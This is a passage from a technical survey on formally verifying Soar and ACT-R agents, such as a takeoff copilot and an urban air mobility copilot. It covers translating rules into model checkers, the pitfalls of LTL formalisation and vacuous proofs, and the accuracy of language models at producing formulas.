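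The Army paper's claim that developers validated models only by testing is out of date. O'Halloran published his translation of Soar into CSP in 2008, and a team model-checked a Soar copilot in 2018. The Soar project's list of publications includes a 2026 framework for translating Soar models into PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities. However, a translated model can still have too many states to search.

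## Translating agent rules into a model that can be checked

To prove properties of a Soar or ACT-R agent, engineers usually translate its rules into a language that already has a formal semantics, then run a model checker on the translation. The result applies to the agent only if the translation is faithful.

### Faithfulness

A translation is faithful for a given property if every behaviour of the agent that matters to that property also appears in the model. Let h be a function that takes a full state of the agent and keeps only the facts that the model records. For the two-rule copilot, h could keep whether the speed has reached V1, whether an engine has failed and which call the copilot made last. The model is faithful if h takes every starting state of the agent to a starting state of the model and if, for all states s and s′ that the agent can reach,

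if s → s′ in the agent, then h(s) → h(s′) in the model.

Every run of the agent then has a counterpart in the model, so if no run of the model contains a forbidden call, the agent never makes one.

The condition requires the model to include every run of the agent, but the model may also have runs that the agent does not. An extra run can cause a false alarm, which wastes some of the engineer's time. This is less dangerous than the false proof that a missing run can cause.

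The earlier table of four states leaves out braking to lower speeds. Suppose an engine fails at 141 knots, the copilot calls "continue", and the pilot brakes anyway. When the speed drops to 139 knots, the abandon rule matches and the copilot calls "abandon". A search of the table would miss this run because state 4 leads only to itself, and would wrongly show that the copilot never calls "abandon" after "continue".

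A model that yields probabilities has to meet a stricter condition, because each behaviour must also have the right probability.

### A copilot of fifteen rules

At the NASA Formal Methods Symposium in 2018, a team presented an automatic translator from Soar to Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata. The team chose Uppaal over other tools because it represents time and displays its counterexamples. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite the translator as a forerunner of their urban copilot, which they translated for nuXmv instead.

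Their agent acts as the pilot who is not flying. It watches the takeoff, makes the standard spoken calls and responds if an engine fails between 80 knots and V1. The team wrote it as 15 Soar rules based on the procedures in a Boeing 737 handbook. They first connected it to the flight simulator X-Plane, which sent it new sensor data every 200 milliseconds, and they made engines fail at various moments.

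A timed automaton consists of clocks, a set of locations, and edges that lead from one location to another. An edge can have a guard, which is a condition for taking it, and an update, which changes some variables. If l is the current location and u the current reading of the clocks, the automaton can take two kinds of step:

- (l, u) → (l, u + d), in which d units of time pass
- (l, u) → (l′, u′), in which the automaton follows an edge whose guard holds.

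The translator turns each Soar rule into one automaton with two locations, Start and Run. The following example shows the method applied by hand to the invented copilot's abandon rule.

1. **Variables.** Soar's working memory is a tree of labelled facts. The translator makes a variable for each path through the tree by joining the labels with underscores, so the airspeed might become `state_airspeed` and the name of the proposed operator `state_operator_name`.
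2. **Guard.** The rule's three conditions become `state_phase == takeoff_roll && state_engine == failed && state_airspeed < 140`, placed on the edge from Start to Run.
3. **Update.** The proposal becomes `state_operator_name = abandon`, on the same edge.
4. **Return.** An edge without a guard leads from Run back to Start, so that the rule can fire again.

Both edges wait for a signal called Run_Rule. A separate automaton, the scheduler, represents Soar's decision cycle by sending this signal. After a rule fires, the scheduler sends Run_Rule again unless the agent has reached its goal. For example, if an engine fails at 120 knots, the abandon rule's automaton moves to Run on one signal and sets the operator's name. On a later signal, the application rule's guard holds, and its automaton sets the speech variable to "abandon".

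The translator covers only part of Soar. It handles conditions joined by "and" and "or", actions that add facts to working memory, and two of Soar's twelve types of preference. It does not handle attributes with several values at once, arithmetic in actions, subgoals or learning.

### Four properties and an overflow

The 2018 study lists four properties. "Airspeed alive" is the call that confirms a working airspeed reading, and "rotate" is the call for the pilot to raise the nose.

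| Requirement in English | What the formula checks |
|---|---|
| An airspeed above 80 knots leads to the "airspeed alive" call | Whenever the airspeed equals 80, the agent eventually selects that call |
| Every run includes the "airspeed alive" call | On every path, the agent eventually selects that call |
| Every run includes the "rotate" call | On every path, the agent eventually selects that call |
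| An engine failure below the threshold speed leads to an abandoned takeoff | Whenever the "abandon" flag is true, the rule that makes the call eventually fires |

Two of the formulas are weaker than their English versions. If the modelled airspeed jumps from 78 to 81 knots, it never equals 80, so the formula about 80 knots is true whatever the agent does. The formula for abandoning the takeoff includes neither the engine nor the speed, so it would still hold if the agent failed to set the flag after an engine failure. None of the four formulas has a time limit, although timing was a reason for choosing Uppaal.

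The team checked the "abandon" property on a model of a takeoff with an engine failure, and Uppaal proved it. They checked the other three on a model of a normal takeoff, but Uppaal stopped with an error because a variable went out of range.

The variable was a counter that the team had added to prevent impasses in Soar. While nothing happens in a normal takeoff, no rule proposes an operator, and Soar would respond to this impasse by opening a subgoal. The team considered subgoals unnecessary for such a simple task, so they made the counter rise while the agent waited. Each increase changed working memory, which was enough to prevent the impasse. But the counter had no upper limit. In the simulator, some event always occurred before it grew too large, but Uppaal also explored a run in which no event occurred.

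It is hard to tell how serious the fault was. By default, a Uppaal integer ranges from −32,768 to 32,767. A counter that starts at zero and rises by one every 100 milliseconds would pass the upper limit after about 55 minutes, far longer than any takeoff roll. The Soar program may also allow larger integers than Uppaal does, in which case the real agent would keep counting. The study concludes that the copilot could "time out, in some respects" when no events occur, but it does not describe a fix.

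The study also describes its use case as deterministic and leaves uncertainty for later work. The hand-made table of four states allowed for an engine failure at any moment, so in that respect it covered more behaviour than a model with a fixed sequence of events.

### Whether the translation matches Soar

The 2018 study assumes that its translation is faithful but does not prove it. It states that the automata should behave equivalently to the Soar agent, at least for the properties checked. It also says the translation algorithm guarantees that each automaton's runs contain all the behaviours of its rule, but gives no proof. Even a proof for each rule would not be enough, because the agent's behaviour also depends on how the scheduler combines the rules. For ACT-R, Gall and Frühwirth proved that their translation neither loses nor adds a step, though only for their own abstract definition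 of the architecture.

As described, the scheduler never compares preferences, so it does not select operators as Soar does. In one passage of the study, its signal makes an enabled rule fire, and in another it makes all enabled rules fire. Uppaal's broadcasts work the second way, since every automaton that can receive a broadcast must do so.

The translation can change what the three takeoff rules do. At 120 knots, with a failed engine and a burst tyre, the real copilot reaches an impasse and stays silent. In the translation, the abandon rule and the tyre rule both write to `state_operator_name`, which can hold only one value. Uppaal carries out the updates in the order in which the model lists the automata, so the rule listed last sets the value. If the tyre rule is last, the model calls "continue". If the abandon rule is last, the model calls "abandon", and Uppaal could prove that the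 copilot always does so when an engine fails below V1, which is false of the real copilot.

The translation also has no step for withdrawing a proposal when its rule stops matching. The automaton returns to Start, but the variable keeps its value until another rule overwrites it.

These differences may be harmless for the 15 rules. A takeoff checklist is largely a fixed sequence, and if only one operator is ever available at a time, the agent has no alternatives to compare. An engineer could test that condition in Uppaal by checking whether any reachable state enables two rules that propose different operators. The study does not report such a check.

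Other translations separate the stages of a decision. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes a script that translates programs in another agent language into PRISM within tens of milliseconds. The resulting model imitates the agent's reasoning cycle in two steps, updating all the beliefs first and then the plans that depend on them, so no plan can act on half-updated beliefs. The designers could then use PRISM to compute the highest probability that the agent would carry out "go left" and "go right" at the same time. A scheduler for Soar would need a similar separation between proposing, selecting and applying an operator.

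### Building the agent from the model

QinetiQ, a British defence company, had taken a different route ten years earlier. O'Halloran reported a subset of Soar designed for formal analysis, a model of that subset in CSP, and a prototype translator called Soar2Csp. The company's engineers checked the translated agents with FDR2, a tool that compares two CSP processes. One process describes the agent and the other describes everything the requirements permit. The tool checks whether

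traces(agent) ⊆ traces(specification),

where a trace is a sequence of events that a process can perform. For the copilot, the specification could permit any sequence of calls except one in which "continue" follows "abandon". The original two-rule copilot would fail this check, and FDR2 would print the offending sequence.

The project also identified "healthiness conditions" that every Soar agent must meet, whatever its task. Freedom from deadlock would be a natural example.

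QinetiQ then implemented the CSP-based agents on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. An aircraft carrying such a chip would not run the usual Soar program, so the CSP model would not need to match it. Engineers would instead have to show that the circuit matched the model, a much smaller task than verifying Soar's source code. However, the designers would still write and test their rules in ordinary Soar, so the chip could behave in ways they did not expect if the two versions differed. The published account is an abstract of a talk and gives no example agent, number of rules or checking time, so it shows that the approach is possible but provides little evidence of how well it works.

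### ACT-R as timed automata

Langenfeld and colleagues translated ACT-R into two networks of automata, one for the architecture and one for the rules and facts of a particular agent. They had to build the architecture network only once. In each cycle, Uppaal explores every choice among the matching rules, so the model includes whichever choice ACT-R's utilities and noise would produce.

The translation was meant to find three kinds of defect that *But does it really do that?* (Langenfeld, Westphal and Albrecht, 2018) had defined: the agent gets stuck before finishing, holds facts in memory that the theory behind the agent rules out, or cannot complete a task in the time people take. Most of the speed tests used an agent that adds two numbers by counting. It knows facts such as "6 follows 5", and it adds 9 to a number by counting up nine times.

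| Agent | Size | States searched | Time on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, always nine steps | 1,000 facts | 165 | 2.7 s |
| Addition, as many steps as the facts allow | 100 facts | 2,931 | 2.5 s |
| Addition, as many steps as the facts allow | 1,000 facts | 29,931 | 254.8 s |
| Addition, with each fact written as a rule | 1,000 rules | 17,230 | 11.9 s |
| Spatial reasoning, from the research literature | about 40 rules | 701 | 0.15 s |

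These are good results, but the addition task is easy for a model checker, even with a thousand rules compared with the Soar copilot's 15. When the agent counts as far as it can, each additional fact adds exactly 30 states, so the agent follows one long path with few branches. A copilot with independent inputs branches at every step, and each new yes-or-no input can double the number of states. The amount of computation needed for checking therefore depends less on the number of rules than on the number of events that can occur in any order.

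Assuming perfect memory also makes the model less faithful, because it has no runs in which the agent fails to recall a stored fact. Langenfeld and colleagues argue that any defect they find under perfect memory would remain under imperfect memory. The model can therefore be used to find errors but not to prove that there are none, because a copilot might get stuck only when it fails to recall V1. The team translated the rules by hand and left automation for future work.

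### An ACT-R driver as a Markov chain

Sometimes the cognitive architecture represents the human rather than the machine. Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture*, started from an existing ACT-R model of a person driving on a motorway. They wanted to calculate the probability of a crash and design an assistance system that would reduce it.

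They did not translate the driver's rules one at a time. They replaced the model with a Markov chain, a state machine in which every step has a probability. The decision to overtake became a formula,

P(change lane) = e^(−αT),

where T is the time gap to the car in front and α is a parameter that sets how readily the driver overtakes. With α = 1, a gap of two seconds gives a probability of 0.14, and a gap of one second gives 0.37. Random noise represents the driver's errors in judging distance.

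A fine grid of road positions would have produced too many states, so Eiras and colleagues kept only the time and the car's lane, position along the road, speed and acceleration. They simulated each lane change in advance, checked it for collisions and stored it as a single step.

In the main example, the driver is 50 metres behind another car, travelling at 25 metres per second while the other car travels at 15. PRISM calculated a crash probability of 0.489. The assistance system could suggest a lane change or braking, and make small corrections to the steering and acceleration. With the best strategy PRISM found, the probability fell to 0.242.

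The reduction is more informative than either number. The driver has five seconds before a collision, and real drivers in that position surely do not crash about half the time. Eiras and colleagues attribute the high probability to distraction, failing memory and limited motor control, but they also say that data still have to confirm their assumptions about drivers. They claim that the Markov chain captures every outcome of the driver model, given the assumed probabilities. Even if it does, PRISM's result, though correct for the chain, is accurate for real drivers only to the extent that the formula matches their behavior.

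### One model for both architectures

A translator for Soar does not work for ACT-R, so each architecture needs its own. The Common Model of Cognition, developed by Laird and others, describes the structure that Soar, ACT-R and similar architectures share. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2025), by Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, applies verification to this shared structure.

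A common model would let engineers verify an agent once and run it on either architecture. But the architectures resolve conflicts differently, as the three takeoff rules showed. The model could leave the choice open and allow either call or silence, which would cover the behavior of both architectures but produce false alarms. If it fixed the choice, it would be wrong for at least one of them.

In 2026, Ganeriwala, Chambers and colleagues followed this with *Formal Analysis of Stochastic Cognitive Models*, the chapter in the proceedings of the NASA Formal Methods Symposium that presents the framework for translating Soar into PRISM. Probabilities matter in Soar because one of its selection methods gives operator i the probability

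e^(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(vⱼ/T),

where vᵢ is the operator's numeric value and T here is a "temperature" that controls how random the choice is. If *abandon takeoff* has the value 2, *continue takeoff* has the value 1 and T = 1, Soar selects *abandon takeoff* with a probability of 0.73. An ordinary timed automaton can represent only that both choices are possible. A probabilistic model can also show that the copilot makes the wrong choice 27 times in 100, which a requirement with a numerical limit needs.

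### Language models as translators

Researchers have also used language models to write or translate rules. In *Comparing LLMs for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Model Development* (2024), Wu, Souza and colleagues used ChatGPT4 and Google Bard to create a driving agent in ACT-R and a model of educational skills in Soar. Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues continued this work in *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2025). *NL2GenSym* (2025) covers translating English into Soar rules. Ramani's *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) covers translating an agent's plan into a model that a checker can process.

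An error in writing the rules has different consequences from an error in translating them. Suppose a language model writes Soar rules from an English procedure and puts "140 or less" where the procedure has "less than 140". A model checker can expose this mistake, provided that someone else wrote the requirement. But if the Soar rules are wrong and a language model changes the condition to the correct one while translating them for Uppaal, the check will miss the error. Uppaal proves that the translated model has the required property, and the faulty agent goes into service on the basis of that proof.

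A conventional translator makes the same mistake every time, so engineers can find it once and correct it. A language model may translate the same rule correctly one time and incorrectly the next, so each translation needs to be checked, for example by running the Soar agent and the translated model on the same inputs and comparing each step. Like testing, this comparison can miss errors that appear only on inputs nobody chose.

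### The objection that the subset leaves too little of Soar

A critic could object that translation succeeds only by removing the features engineers chose the architecture for. The 2018 team chose Soar partly for its learning, but translated a subset with no learning or subgoals. The resulting 15 rules formed a checklist that an engineer could have written directly as a state machine. The survey *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (2020) partly supports this objection. It cites formal versions of Soar and ACT-R, but finds that balancing abstraction against generality in them "is not an easy task".

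The counter in the 2018 copilot also supports the critic's argument, because avoiding a feature of Soar created a new problem. The team added the counter to keep the agent out of subgoals, which their translation could not represent, and the only fault that Uppaal found was in the counter.

One reply is that an agent can use the full architecture during development and only the subset in service. Bhattacharyya describes a process in which engineers code existing checklists as a graph and a Soar agent learns the best path through it offline. The engineers then formally verify the new rules before the online agent uses them. Learning contributes to the design, but the rules stay fixed in service. Pilots can also still read rules written in the subset, and a simple program can reject any rule outside it.

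Engineers can also represent a feature loosely instead of leaving it out. A translator that ignores Soar's preferences could let the model select any proposed operator, just as Langenfeld and colleagues let theirs select any matching ACT-R rule. If the model also included impasses, a proof that the copilot never calls "continue" below V1 would hold for any set of preferences. However, checking the model would produce false alarms about conflicts that the designer has already resolved, as a static checker that ignores preferences does.

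These replies are convincing for a copilot that follows written procedures, because its designers know in advance what it should do. They are much weaker for an agent that must handle situations its designers did not foresee. Such an agent depends on subgoals, in which Soar plans and searches its memories, and a model that allowed every possible result of that reasoning would permit almost any call.

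## Turning operating procedures into formal requirements

A model checker needs both a model of the agent and a property to check it against. For a copilot agent, the properties come from flight manuals, checklists and pilots' judgement, all expressed in ordinary language. Even a perfect translation of the agent into a model therefore leaves a gap between what people want the agent to do and the formula the tool checks.

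Suppose again that the hypothetical copilot must call "abandon" whenever an engine fails below V1, which is 140 knots. Three things can be wrong.

| Fault | Example | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong agent | The abandon rule tests for a speed below 130 knots | The checker prints a counterexample at 135 knots |
| Wrong requirement | The crew worked out V1 for a dry runway, but the runway is wet | The property passes, and the aircraft can still overrun |
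| Wrong formalisation | The formula means "if the copilot calls 'abandon', an engine has failed below V1" | The property passes, even for a copilot that never speaks |

The formula in the last row has its "if" and "then" reversed. If the error had made a correct agent fail, someone would have investigated, but engineers have much less reason to recheck a property that passes.

Most of the formulas below are in linear temporal logic, or LTL, which describes a run step by step:

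- G p: p holds at every step.
- F p: p holds now or at some later step.
- X p: p holds at the next step.
- p U q ("p until q"): q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it.

A correct formula for the requirement is G((engine failed ∧ speed < V1) → F "abandon"), where ∧ means "and" and → means "if … then". An LTL property passes only if every run of the model satisfies it.

### From crew training to contracts

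Bhattacharyya and colleagues completed the translation from procedures to formulas for their urban copilot. They drew its requirements from published scenarios for urban air mobility, discussions with an expert on human-machine teams, and crew resource management, which trains airline crews to work together. Crew members learn to wait for an acknowledgement when they pass on information, and the pilot in command listens to the others but makes the final decision. If a position sensor is faulty, the agent must therefore report the fault and receive the pilot's decision, so the interface needs a message for each.

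The researchers described the agent, the pilot and the sensors in AADL, a standard language for the components and connections of embedded systems. They then wrote contracts for the agent and the pilot in AGREE, a tool that works on AADL models. A contract lists what a component guarantees if its assumptions about its inputs hold. AGREE uses the contracts to prove properties of the whole system without analyzing the inner workings of each component.

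The agent's main contract specifies which sensor is active, that is, which one the aircraft navigates by. If the agent recommended another sensor at the previous step and the pilot agrees that the active one is unreliable, the recommended sensor becomes active. Otherwise the active sensor stays the same.

AGREE proved nine properties of the team. One is that the active sensor does not change if the pilot disagrees with the warning. Three others are that GPS, the laser scanner and the inertial sensor can never be the only reliable sensor. These three follow from the agent's definition of reliability rather than from facts about the equipment. The agent counts a sensor as reliable if the position it reports is close to that of at least one other sensor. Closeness is mutual, so that other sensor must count as reliable too. If two sensors had the same error, they would both count as reliable,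 and the third, correct one would not. A proof from these contracts cannot reveal that problem, because the definition is part of the requirement.

### The Soar agent and its translation

AGREE shows that the team has the nine properties, provided that the agent and the pilot both keep their contracts. To check whether the agent keeps its contract, Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote the agent in Soar, with seven groups of rules that run from initialisation to final touchdown. They tested it in the X-Plane simulator with a model of the AW609, a tiltrotor aircraft. A separate Java program calculates sensor errors and routes, and the Soar rules make the decisions.

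Their translator turns the rules into a nuXmv model with two main states. In Start, the model evaluates the conditions of all the operators, and in Run it applies the selected rule. For example, one Soar rule proposes the operator *takeoff* when the current state has the name "takeoff", the flight mode is vertical and the throttle is below 0.9. In nuXmv, this rule becomes a line in a list that sets the operator's next value:

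- If the model is in Run and the rule's three conditions hold, the next operator is `takeoff`.
- If no line in the list applies, the operator stays the same.

nuXmv uses the first line whose condition holds. The translator puts operators with a priority at the top of the list and the rest at the bottom, and it recognises only these two levels. The model shares two weaknesses with the earlier translation into Uppaal: the order of the list settles any conflict between operators of equal priority, and an operator stays in place after its rule stops matching.

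The team ran 24 queries on the unreliable-sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing. The longest query took 67 execution steps in the first scenario and 140 in the second.

### Nine errors

Formal verification and simulation together exposed nine errors, which the study sorts into four types.

| Type | Error |
|---|---|
| Agent design | The agent had no rule for the pilot's "agree" or "disagree", because the Java program was handling the reply |
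| Agent design | The rules covered a throttle below 0.9 and above 0.9 but not exactly 0.9, and the throttle went above its maximum of 1.0 |
| Agent design | The agent did not respond to the pilot's selection after an aborted landing |
| Agent design | The agent never reset its "abort landing" flag to "no" after dealing with the abort |
| Agent design | The agent did not check that the sensor it was switching to was reliable |
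| Translation | The translator included Soar's "superstate" marker, which the model did not need |
| Translation | The translator declared some variables as integers, although the agent used them as real numbers |
| Agent requirement | The formula for choosing the recommended sensor had its parentheses in the wrong place |
| Pilot "requirement" | The pilot's selection of a landing site came one step after the options were ready, which was too late |

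The five design errors are the kind that verification is meant to find, and the gap at exactly 0.9 is a missing case that a static checker could also have found. The misplaced parentheses are a wrong formalisation, and the late selection looks like one too. None of the nine is clearly a wrong requirement, where the agent does what the team asked for but the team asked for the wrong thing. This is not surprising, because AGREE and nuXmv can compare an agent with formulas, and formulas with one another, but cannot check either against what a pilot needs. The simulations could have revealed a wrong requirement, but only in scenarios the team had already thought of.

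### Proofs that depended on the model

The translator has to infer the types that Soar rules leave out. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that when one type was declared wrongly, for example that of the air-brake variable, every property that should have failed passed instead. They noticed the type errors because properties passed immediately.

The study does not explain why this happened, but one likely cause is that the model no longer had any infinite runs. Suppose the model declares the air brake as an integer and also requires its next value to be 0.5. No next state can satisfy both conditions, so no run can continue. nuXmv checks LTL properties on infinite runs, and any claim about all such runs is true if there are none. An engineer can test for this by checking a property and then its negation. Every infinite run satisfies one or the other, so both can pass only if the model has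 no infinite runs.

The results also depended on a model of the aircraft. The team used data from X-Plane to build an "input template", which relates the throttle to the altitude and sets the thresholds for sensor errors. When they removed it, nuXmv produced new counterexamples. In one, the altitude stayed at zero although the throttle was at maximum. In another, the sensors developed an error but recovered before the agent diagnosed it.

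An engineer can reasonably exclude the case where a healthy aircraft at full throttle never leaves the ground. Excluding brief sensor errors is harder to justify, because GPS may well fail for a moment between tall buildings and then recover. If the template rules out such errors, the proofs do not apply to flights in which they happen. Every assumption about the aircraft or its surroundings limits the proofs in this way, so someone has to justify each one or have a runtime monitor check it in flight.

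### What "until" requires

To check the contract about the active sensor, Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave nuXmv this property, slightly shortened here:

(sensor-to-use = nil) U (pilot agrees ∧ a sensor is faulty)

The value "nil" means the agent has not yet chosen a replacement sensor. nuXmv proved the property for the translated agent. According to the study, the property checks that the agent does not change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees.

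*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the standard definition of "until", which requires the right-hand side to become true eventually. The table applies this definition to four short runs, each of which stays in its last state forever.

| Run | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent waits for the pilot | nil | nil; GPS faulty, pilot agrees | laser | laser | true |
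| Agent switches without asking | nil | laser; GPS faulty | laser; GPS faulty, pilot agrees | laser | false |
| Nothing goes wrong | nil | nil | nil | nil | false |
| Agent later overrides the pilot | nil | nil; GPS faulty, pilot agrees | laser; pilot rejects a new warning | GPS | true |

The property gives the right answer for only the first two runs. It is false for an uneventful flight because the pilot never agrees that a sensor is faulty. nuXmv proved the property for every run of the model, so the model cannot have included an uneventful flight or a pilot who rejected every warning. Presumably the input template always produced a fault and the pilot's agreement.

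In the last run, the agent changes sensors against the pilot's wishes, which the contract forbids. The property still holds because it constrains nothing after the first agreement. It also allows the agent to switch to a faulty sensor, so it could not have exposed the missing reliability check. The team found that error when they compared the AGREE contract with the Soar agent.

A closer match to the contract would be, for every possible value s,

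G((sensor = s ∧ X(sensor ≠ s)) → (pilot agrees ∧ a sensor is faulty)).

This formula is true for the first and third runs and false for the second and fourth. It is still weaker than the contract, because it allows the agent to stop using GPS after the pilot agrees that the laser scanner is faulty.

The team does not discuss these runs in the study but acknowledges that the property "is not a perfect semantic match" for the contract. The team had designed the AADL model and the Soar agent in parallel, and the agent had no recommended sensor for a formula to refer to. AGREE's contracts can also refer directly to a variable's previous value, which is awkward in nuXmv. As a result, the nuXmv proof does not establish everything that AGREE's proof assumes. AGREE's proof assumes that the agent satisfies its contract at every step, while the nuXmv property covers only the first change of sensor.

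People often misread "until" in LTL formulas. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested students and researchers on LTL. When asked to put formulas into English, half of one class and nine of eleven students in a later group forgot that the right-hand side of "until" has to happen. Two of the 29 researchers made the same mistake.

### Properties that pass trivially

A property can pass vacuously, meaning that the part that matters played no role in the result. Gurfinkel and Chechik give the example "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which is true of any system that never receives a request. According to a 1997 report from IBM's Haifa laboratory, which they quote, about 20% of properties typically passed vacuously in the first checks of a new hardware design, and every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the property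 or the assumed environment.

One of the patterns printed in the urban copilot study, F(X p → q), is especially easy to satisfy. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list it for both normal operation and emergencies. In one example, p means that a counter for detecting the switch to the laser scanner is at most 5, and q means that the laser scanner is in use. The agent is presumably meant to switch before the counter passes 5.

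But an "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false, so F(X p → q) is true of any run in which p is false at some step after the first. It fails only if p holds at every step after the first and q never holds. If the agent does nothing and the counter rises to 6, p becomes false, so the delay that the formula was meant to forbid satisfies it. Moving the brackets to give F(X(p → q)) does not help.

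This follows from the operators' definitions, though the study does not comment on it. The printed pattern may only loosely summarize the formulas the team ran. For other queries, the team used G(p → F q), the usual form for "whenever p happens, q follows". That form is much stronger, but it also passes vacuously if p never happens.

Tools can detect many vacuous passes automatically. If the suspect part occurs only once in the formula, the tool replaces it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the property harder to satisfy, and checks again. With q replaced by "false", G(p → F q) can pass only if p never happens, so a pass shows that the original result was vacuous. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes vacuity checking as a standard step in commercial model checkers. The copilot study does not report using it.

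### What a requirement on a pilot means

The pilot in the AADL model also has a contract. The pilot answers "agree" or "disagree" at the step after the agent reports a sensor as unreliable, and at no other time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues put "requirements" in quotation marks for the pilot, because engineers cannot impose a requirement on a person as they can on a program.

The proof assumes that the pilot keeps the contract. One of the nine properties is that whenever the active sensor is unreliable, the pilot disagreed with the warning, the sensor has only just failed, or no reliable sensor was available at the previous step. Suppose GPS fails while the other two sensors still work, and the pilot is busy and says nothing. At the next step, GPS is still active, the pilot has not disagreed, the failure is no longer new, and a reliable sensor was available at the previous step. The property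 is then false, but AGREE's proof is still correct because this pilot has broken the contract. The 2021 study left silent pilots to future work, and the two-step counterexample that Ganeriwala and colleagues later found was of this kind.

Sometimes the interface can enforce an assumption in the contract. In the team's example, a pilot should abort a landing only during the landing phase. If the display greys out that option at all other times, the assumption becomes a requirement on the display, which engineers can verify. But a display cannot make a pilot respond to a warning. Designers depend on training for that, and the team suggests testing the assumption with human operators in a simulator. The contract states the response time in model steps, so someone would have to decide how many seconds a step represents before a simulator trial could confirm the assumption.

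*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu) reviews two main ways to include human users in formal verification. One is to model only the interface and check what it allows. Campos and Harrison did this for a medical syringe pump with 54 interface states, checking how a user could get from each state to every other, a total of 2,862 ordered pairs. Such a check can show that a nurse is able to correct a wrong dose, but not that the nurse will notice it.

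The other way is to model the operator's tasks too and check the safety of the person and machine together. This can find harmful combinations that checking either one alone would miss. Bolton and colleagues also cover mode confusion, in which an operator loses track of what the automation is doing and then takes a wrong action or omits a necessary one. The urban copilot could cause mode confusion if the pilot still believed the aircraft was navigating by GPS after a switch to the laser scanner.

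A model has to match the real system, as Bolton and colleagues point out. That match is harder to establish for people than for rules, because an engineer can compare a translated rule with the Soar program but can compare a model of a pilot only with observations of pilots.

### Templates and language models

One way to avoid wrong formalisations is to write requirements in restricted English that a program can convert into formulas by fixed rules. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), on a robot that helps people dress, uses NASA's requirements tool FRET for this. Each requirement has fields for the mode, condition, component, timing and response, from which FRET generates the formula. The copilot's requirement might read: "In takeoff mode, when an engine has failed and the speed is below V1, the copilot shall immediately satisfy call = abandon."

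FRET can also check whether a set of requirements is realisable, meaning that some system could satisfy all of them whatever happens around it. Suppose the copilot must also call "continue" immediately if a tyre bursts at 100 knots or more, and must never make both calls at once. If an engine fails and a tyre bursts at 120 knots, no agent can meet all three requirements. A realisability check would find this conflict before anyone wrote the agent's rules.

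Writing in restricted English still requires knowing the template, and most existing manuals are in ordinary prose, so researchers have tried using language models as translators. Ma, Wen and colleagues (*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, 2025) tested them on 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. Ma, Liang and colleagues (*Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, 2026) tested them on 79 requirements for software that turns a satellite towards the Sun. Newcomb and Ochoa (*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, 2026) gave 15 varied requirements to six models, five times each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand.

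| Study | Method | Formulas that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (2025) | GPT-4o, asked directly | 43.8% |
| Ma and colleagues (2025) | GPT-4o breaks the sentence into a tree, and fixed rules produce the formula | 88.4% |
| Ma and colleagues (2026) | Three models, asked directly | 15–35% |
| Ma and colleagues (2026) | The same models with a dictionary of signals and sentence templates | 75–85% |
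| Newcomb and Ochoa | Six models, with two worked examples in the prompt | 63–83% at the first attempt |

The two spacecraft studies used GPT-4o and models of similar age, so current models may do better. But the rates leave out some of the difficulty. The 2025 benchmark excluded requirements with explicit time limits, such as a response within five seconds, because LTL cannot express them directly. A copilot has many such requirements. In the 2026 satellite study, aerospace engineers reviewed and corrected the dictionary entries. Even with that help, the best version produced 9 wrong formulas and wrote formulas for 3 statements that contained nothing to check.

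The most dangerous errors are formulas that remain true when the system breaks the requirement. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 of these. For example, one requirement allowed a manual override except under two named conditions. A typical answer permitted the override when neither condition applied but didn't forbid it when one did, so a system that always permitted the override would pass. Only 17% of first attempts at this requirement were correct. With five attempts per requirement, the models produced at least one correct formula for 87–93% of the requirements, but someone still had to recognise it.

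The reference answers can also be doubtful. One requirement in the 2025 study is that an angle shall be the weighted average from two navigation modules unless the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. The experts translated "unless" as "until". By the standard definition of "until", their formula is false for a flight that uses both modules throughout and never regains GPS, although that flight breaks no requirement. GPT-4o wrote that the average applies whenever both modules are active and neither exception holds. The study marks this translation as wrong, but it is arguably closer to the English.

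People also make many mistakes at this task. In two of their surveys, Greenman and colleagues found errors in 28% of researchers' translations from English to LTL and in 47% of students' translations. The most common error was leaving out "always". A formula can therefore be wrong even when an expert writes it. The questions concerned coloured lights and a toy-like locomotive rather than spacecraft, so these rates do not show whether people or language models are better translators.

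A practical safeguard is to write a few short runs for each requirement, ask a pilot which ones are acceptable, and check that the formula holds for those runs and fails for the others. The pilot does not need to know any logic. Runs showing an uneventful flight and a second change of sensor would have been enough to expose the fault in the "until" property.

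## Why learning during operation undoes earlier verification

Even checking a correct formula on a faithful model gives evidence only about the knowledge the agent had at the time. If the agent then learns during operation, the evidence is about an earlier version of the agent. How much of the evidence still applies depends on what the agent learned and what the model assumed.

### What changes when a Soar agent learns

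| Kind of learning | When the change happens | Part of the verified model affected |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | A subgoal returns a result | The rules, and so the steps the agent can take |
| Reinforcement learning | The agent selects its next operator that has learned values | The choice between proposed operators |
| New semantic memories | A rule stores a fact | The facts that a later lookup can return |
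| New episodic memories | A decision ends | The past situations that a later lookup can return |

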